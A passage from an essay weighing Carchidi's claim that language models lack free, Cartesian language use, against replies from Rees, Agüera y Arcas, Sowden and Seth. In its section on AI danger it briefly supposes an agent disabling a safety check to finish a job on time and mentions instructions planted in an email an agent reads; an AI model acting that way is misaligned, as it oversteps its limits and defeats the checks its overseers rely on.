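In *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, Carchidi expects foreseeable systems to become more productive while remaining bound to their inputs. He thinks it reasonable to expect further advances in mathematics with the help of LLMs, but he does not predict whether AGI will arrive.

Whether such systems would count as AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, the argument has no bearing on it, because Carchidi concedes that ability can grow without creativity. An article in *Nature* has argued that LLMs already qualify if they are judged by the standard used for people and not expected to be perfect. *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a critical response in Tech Policy Press, traces that claim to functionalism, the view that a system is intelligent if it consistently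 behaves as if it were. It also suggests that those who make the claim would probably agree that an LLM contains no human-like thought. If so, people can agree with much of what Carchidi says about minds and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

Voss and Jovanović instead require AGI to adapt to changing circumstances and initiate actions by itself, which sounds closer to what Carchidi finds missing. But a machine could do both in response to data from its surroundings, and he would still call it impelled. His condition is stricter than any definition of AGI discussed here, so a system might meet all of them and still fail his test.

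### What follows for danger from AI

In his June 2026 newsletter, Carchidi is impatient with much of the talk about AI's consequences. He complains that some people seem too eager to announce "our impending obsolescence" and use the possibility of mass unemployment to sustain a public persona, "all in the name of safety and genuine concern". He also thinks that claims about the rate of progress often lack a shared, public framework. The first complaint is about the people making the predictions and doesn't address whether the predictions are right. Carchidi calls the commercial effects of LLMs "still-uncertain". The second complaint is more substantive, because people who understand LLMs differently will also disagree about what counts as progress.

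A system can have large effects without having a mind. Farrell and colleagues, who reject the idea that LLMs are intelligent agents, illustrate this with markets and bureaucracies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building up. Markets produced the crash without having intentions. Farrell and colleagues argue that seeing LLMs as this sort of technology should raise estimates of their potential impact, because print and markets helped transform whole societies.

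Creativity and harm are just as loosely connected in an individual AI system. A person can instruct a model to write malicious software, and the software will work equally well whether the model was inclined or impelled to write it. An employer deciding whether to replace a translator with an AI system will look at the translations and the price. Both outcomes depend on what Carchidi calls productivity, and his argument sets no upper limit on a machine's productivity.

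A machine whose output depends on its inputs can still be hard to control, because not all of those inputs come from the person in charge. A stranger can put instructions in an email that an agent reads. Even when no input is malicious, knowing that the output depends on the inputs isn't enough to predict it. For example, an agent told to finish a job by morning might disable a safety check that slows it down.

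His argument does count against one kind of danger, that a machine will come up with a project of its own without any instructions or input. Few warnings about AI depend on that possibility. Most are about systems that people put to work and that then do something nobody wanted, which an impelled machine can also do.

Safety assessors therefore have to determine what a system can do and what would stop it, and neither depends on whether it would pass Descartes's test.

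## How readers and opponents have answered

A search found only one direct reply to Carchidi, a reader's letter in Philosophy Now whose writer mostly agrees with him. Scholarly papers that cite him may contain others. The stronger opposition comes from people who were not writing about him. Tobias Rees, a former humanities professor, and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas both start from Descartes's distinction between people and machines. Rees thinks language models have erased it, and Agüera y Arcas thinks they have weakened it.

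### A letter about learning languages

Colin Sowden, a reader from Abergavenny, wrote to the magazine because he thought Carchidi's essay had implications for language teaching. He accepts that the appropriate use of language is obscure and hard to reproduce in a machine. He takes no side on whether infants have an inborn language faculty, as Chomsky holds, or learn to speak in much the same way as they learn other skills.

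Sowden also compares LLMs with language learners. Teachers traditionally explained the rules of a new language by comparing it with the pupil's own, and in the 1960s they added constant repetition of model sentences. Neither method produced more than rudimentary skills, which Sowden likens to the ability of LLMs "to reproduce only what had previously been provided as input". Teachers then began placing learners in different situations and using feedback to make their responses more appropriate. This only partly worked, because the learners lacked the sustained exposure that a child gets. Sowden concludes that nobody really knows how people learn a first or a second language, and he thinks it is just as unclear how to make machines creative with language.

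Carchidi's comparison between drilled pupils and LLMs doesn't hold up. He accepts evidence that even GPT-2 produced sentence structures not in its training data. The pupil's problem is also nearly the reverse of the model's. A beginner who knows two hundred words of Italian can ignore a question about the railway station and ask whether her teacher is married, so she has the freedom that Carchidi says models lack, even though she has very little of what he calls productivity. LLMs also don't have the shortage of exposure that held back the later classes, since they train on far more text than any child hears.

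The magazine printed three other letters about machines alongside Sowden's, but none answers Carchidi. Robin Peterson responds to an article on AI as an ethical "black box", and Peter Spurrier responds to one on virtual reality. Megan Russo defends the philosopher John Searle's view that a robot running a program understands nothing.

### Rees on machines that have words

Rees (2022), in *Non-Human Words*, examines GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. His essay predates Carchidi's earliest known article on the subject. Most of his argument is historical. Until about 1600, he writes, people understood language as a divine gift that gave access to the true order of things. Descartes and Thomas Hobbes turned it into a human power to name and organise the world. For Descartes, it also separated people from animals and machines, and Rees thinks this division shaped how people in the modern West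 understood themselves for the next four hundred years. The division depended on the assumption that only humans have words. GPT-3 could write stories, translate and imitate an author's style, so Rees concludes that the assumption is false and the division can't survive.

Rees expects critics to say that GPT-3 doesn't really have words because it doesn't grasp what they mean. He considers the linguist Emily Bender the most articulate of these critics. Bender defines meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, and argues that a model trained only on text has access only to the form. Rees responds that her idea of language is recent, without trying to show that GPT-3 has access to more than form. He credits the philosopher Ernst Cassirer with first treating language, early in the twentieth century, as the means by which people create meaning in a world that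 has none of its own. Rees says that this idea would have made no sense in earlier periods, so critics can't present it as a timeless truth.

Rees prefers a structuralist account of language. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished *parole*, the act of speaking, from *langue*, the system of signs that speakers are born into. A child born in Lyon, for example, learns that the French word for "table" is feminine; she doesn't decide it. Rees describes GPT-3 as structuralism turned into engineering, because it calculates which words are likely to follow others and then produces text without a human speaker. He argues that if a machine can take part in language by working out the system's internal logic, it makes no difference to language who or what is speaking. On this view, human language is one variety among many, along with the clicks of sperm whales and the output of LLMs,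 though Rees adds that it differs from whale clicks in some fundamental way.

Rees rejects Carchidi's premise that a language user is defined by how it uses language. In his Philosophy Now essay, Carchidi replies that Rees takes up Descartes's remarks but leaves out the twentieth-century work that followed, in which linguists separated the unbounded capacity for language from its free use. He regards LLMs as "simply a different type of thing" because they do not use language freely.

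The reply is brief, but Saussure's distinction strengthens it. Saussure set speaking aside to study the language system, whereas Descartes's test is about speaking. A machine that has mastered the system may still use it very differently from a person. Descartes also never claimed that only people can produce words, and the passage Rees quotes includes his remark that magpies and parrots can utter them.

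Even so, Rees is right that something important has changed. Descartes thought that no machine could arrange its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, and chatbots now do this. To exclude them, Carchidi has to rely on Chomsky's later version of the test, which explicitly requires freedom from stimuli. He finds that requirement already in Descartes's remark about a machine that speaks when something touches it. But a machine with a fixed cry for each touch is very different from a chatbot, and it's hard to know what Descartes would have thought of one.

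Carchidi does not answer the claim that ideas about language belong to their time. He hardly needs to, because the age of an idea is poor evidence about whether it is true. The germ theory of disease is also recent by Rees's standards. The history matters more for self-understanding, the subject on which Carchidi ends his essay. If enough people come to think they share language with machines, their understanding of themselves will change, whether or not they are right. Carchidi calls this kind of self-doubt a misunderstanding "of our own making".

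Carchidi discusses animals, which Rees places on the same scale as people and machines. The science writer Philip Ball argues that fruit flies and cockroaches have agency because they can respond in different ways to the same stimulus and select a response that serves a goal. Carchidi distinguishes this from intellectual freedom. A cockroach that runs from a puff of air may take a random path, but the puff still caused it to run. He also says that animals communicate only about their immediate surroundings. That claim is too strong, because a honeybee's dance directs other bees to flowers well away from the hive, though no one has seen a bee use it to share memories for their own sake.

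Rees later extended his claim from words to intelligence. In excerpts from his Noema piece *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, which a blog reposted in May 2026, he writes that the distinction between humans and machines gave modern people a "scaffold" for understanding themselves, and that intelligent technical systems break it. Carchidi can grant that these systems are intelligent and still keep a distinction, because his rests on freedom. But this leaves him a much narrower distinction than the one Rees describes. In Descartes's view, machines could not reason at all, whereas Carchidi accepts that a machine has settled an open problem in mathematics.

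### Agüera y Arcas on learning from examples

Agüera y Arcas published his essay about Descartes in Big Think in November 2026. The passage that Downes quotes from it makes a short argument:

1. Nobody programs LLMs to carry out specific tasks.
2. LLMs do not merely imitate. They learn, by generalising from individual examples and feedback to broader patterns.
3. People learn by generalising in this way too.
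4. The "dogma that the human mind and AI have nothing in common" is therefore increasingly hard to defend.

Agüera y Arcas adds that the models do not work like brains and are not equivalent to people. Downes, who writes about online learning, agrees with him and had posted his own article, "Non-Cartesian Learning", the day before.

The passage's third step conflicts with one of Carchidi's supporting claims, although the passage isn't about him. In Philosophy Now, Carchidi says that LLM training is highly idealised compared with how people acquire language, because the models are "not in the world learning how to use language in response to experiences". He gives this as one of three reasons to doubt that the models can express thoughts without limit.

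Both descriptions of learning can be accurate, because Agüera y Arcas is describing what the learner does with its examples, while Carchidi is describing where they come from. A small child who says "goed" has generalised from words like "played", and a model given an unfamiliar verb may add the same ending. But the child has often heard "played" while somebody was playing, whereas a model trained on text has only the surrounding words.

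Agüera y Arcas's conclusion is also too modest to undermine Carchidi's argument, since Carchidi accepts that models, like people, have productivity. To refute him, someone would have to show that a system that learns as people do will also use what it has learned as freely as they do. A conscript may have learned to march the same way as a child who marches for fun, but the conscript marches because he is ordered to.

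Agüera y Arcas makes bolder claims in Noema's *AI Is Evolving* (2025), where he and James Manyika start from Turing's universal machine and present intelligence as a form of computation. Carchidi accepts Turing's result too, but only as an explanation of how finite means can produce unlimited sentences. He writes in Philosophy Now that the way people use language "seems to put it beyond the scope of computation per se", because it is neither determined nor random, yet appropriate.

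On this point the two men contradict each other, and neither has a proof. Turing's result doesn't establish that someone who changes the subject at dinner is carrying out a computation. Carchidi starts from what observers notice about speech, which is that it isn't gibberish and that they can't see a cause that determines it. But speech produced by a computation hidden in the speaker's brain might look the same to them. Carchidi himself calls it an open question whether a future AI system could use language as people do.

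The hardest challenge for Carchidi is that evidence from a model's output would not change his verdict, however good that output became. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar complaint, in a text published by the Long Now Foundation, about people who insist that a model cannot be intelligent no matter what it does. He also argued in 2022 that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense".

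His published work gives a partial answer. Engineers can check his claims about how a model turns inputs into outputs, and those claims could have proved false. That puts him in a better position than someone who says only that models don't really understand, though his exception for programmed silence weakens the answer.

Sripada thinks LLMs are starting to make open-ended language use less mysterious, and so challenges a different premise, that nobody can explain it in mechanical terms. Carchidi's distinction between copying and explaining applies here too. It is a fair objection when the goal is to explain how people use language, since a model may produce fitting sentences by means that no brain uses. But a working model still gives researchers a mechanism to study, and Descartes thought no such mechanism could exist.

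Other opponents doubt that language is so closely tied to thought. Carchidi cites a 2024 paper by Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who argue that language is primarily a tool for communication. If they are right, a machine's failure to use language as people do may reveal little about whether it thinks. Carchidi replies that this neglects the original Cartesian problem, because people can apply language at will to any subject. He also warns that researchers may stretch the word "communication" until it explains nothing, as Skinner did with "stimulus". His reply gives a reason to keep studying the free use of language, but it doesn't show that a mind needs it. A man who has lost his language after a stroke may still play chess well, and he would fail Descartes's test even though he clearly has a mind.

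### Seth and the question of consciousness

In the same passage as his reply to Rees, Carchidi mentions the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who asks which kinds of linguistic behaviour are genuine evidence of conscious experience. Carchidi's argument doesn't answer that question. Readers could easily think it does, because people who doubt that machines have minds are often thinking about consciousness. Russo's letter about Searle, for instance, treats a robot's lack of understanding and its lack of consciousness as the same thing.

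In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Noema published the essay, which won the English-language prize in the 2025 Berggruen essay competition. Seth and Carchidi are both sceptical about claims made for AI, but Seth asks whether a system has any experience, while Carchidi asks how a speaker's words relate to the circumstances in which they are spoken.

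Being conscious or alive is different from being able to converse. Almost everyone would say that a dog with a thorn in its paw feels pain, and the dog is certainly alive, but it can't hold a conversation. A machine might one day talk as freely as a person and feel nothing, in which case it would meet Carchidi's conditions without being conscious.

Carchidi and Seth also differ over what a machine would need. Carchidi doesn't rule out silicon, but if Seth is right that experience depends on life, a silicon machine could work exactly as Carchidi requires and still have no experience. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI system can suffer therefore needs an argument like Seth's, because a being can suffer without speaking.
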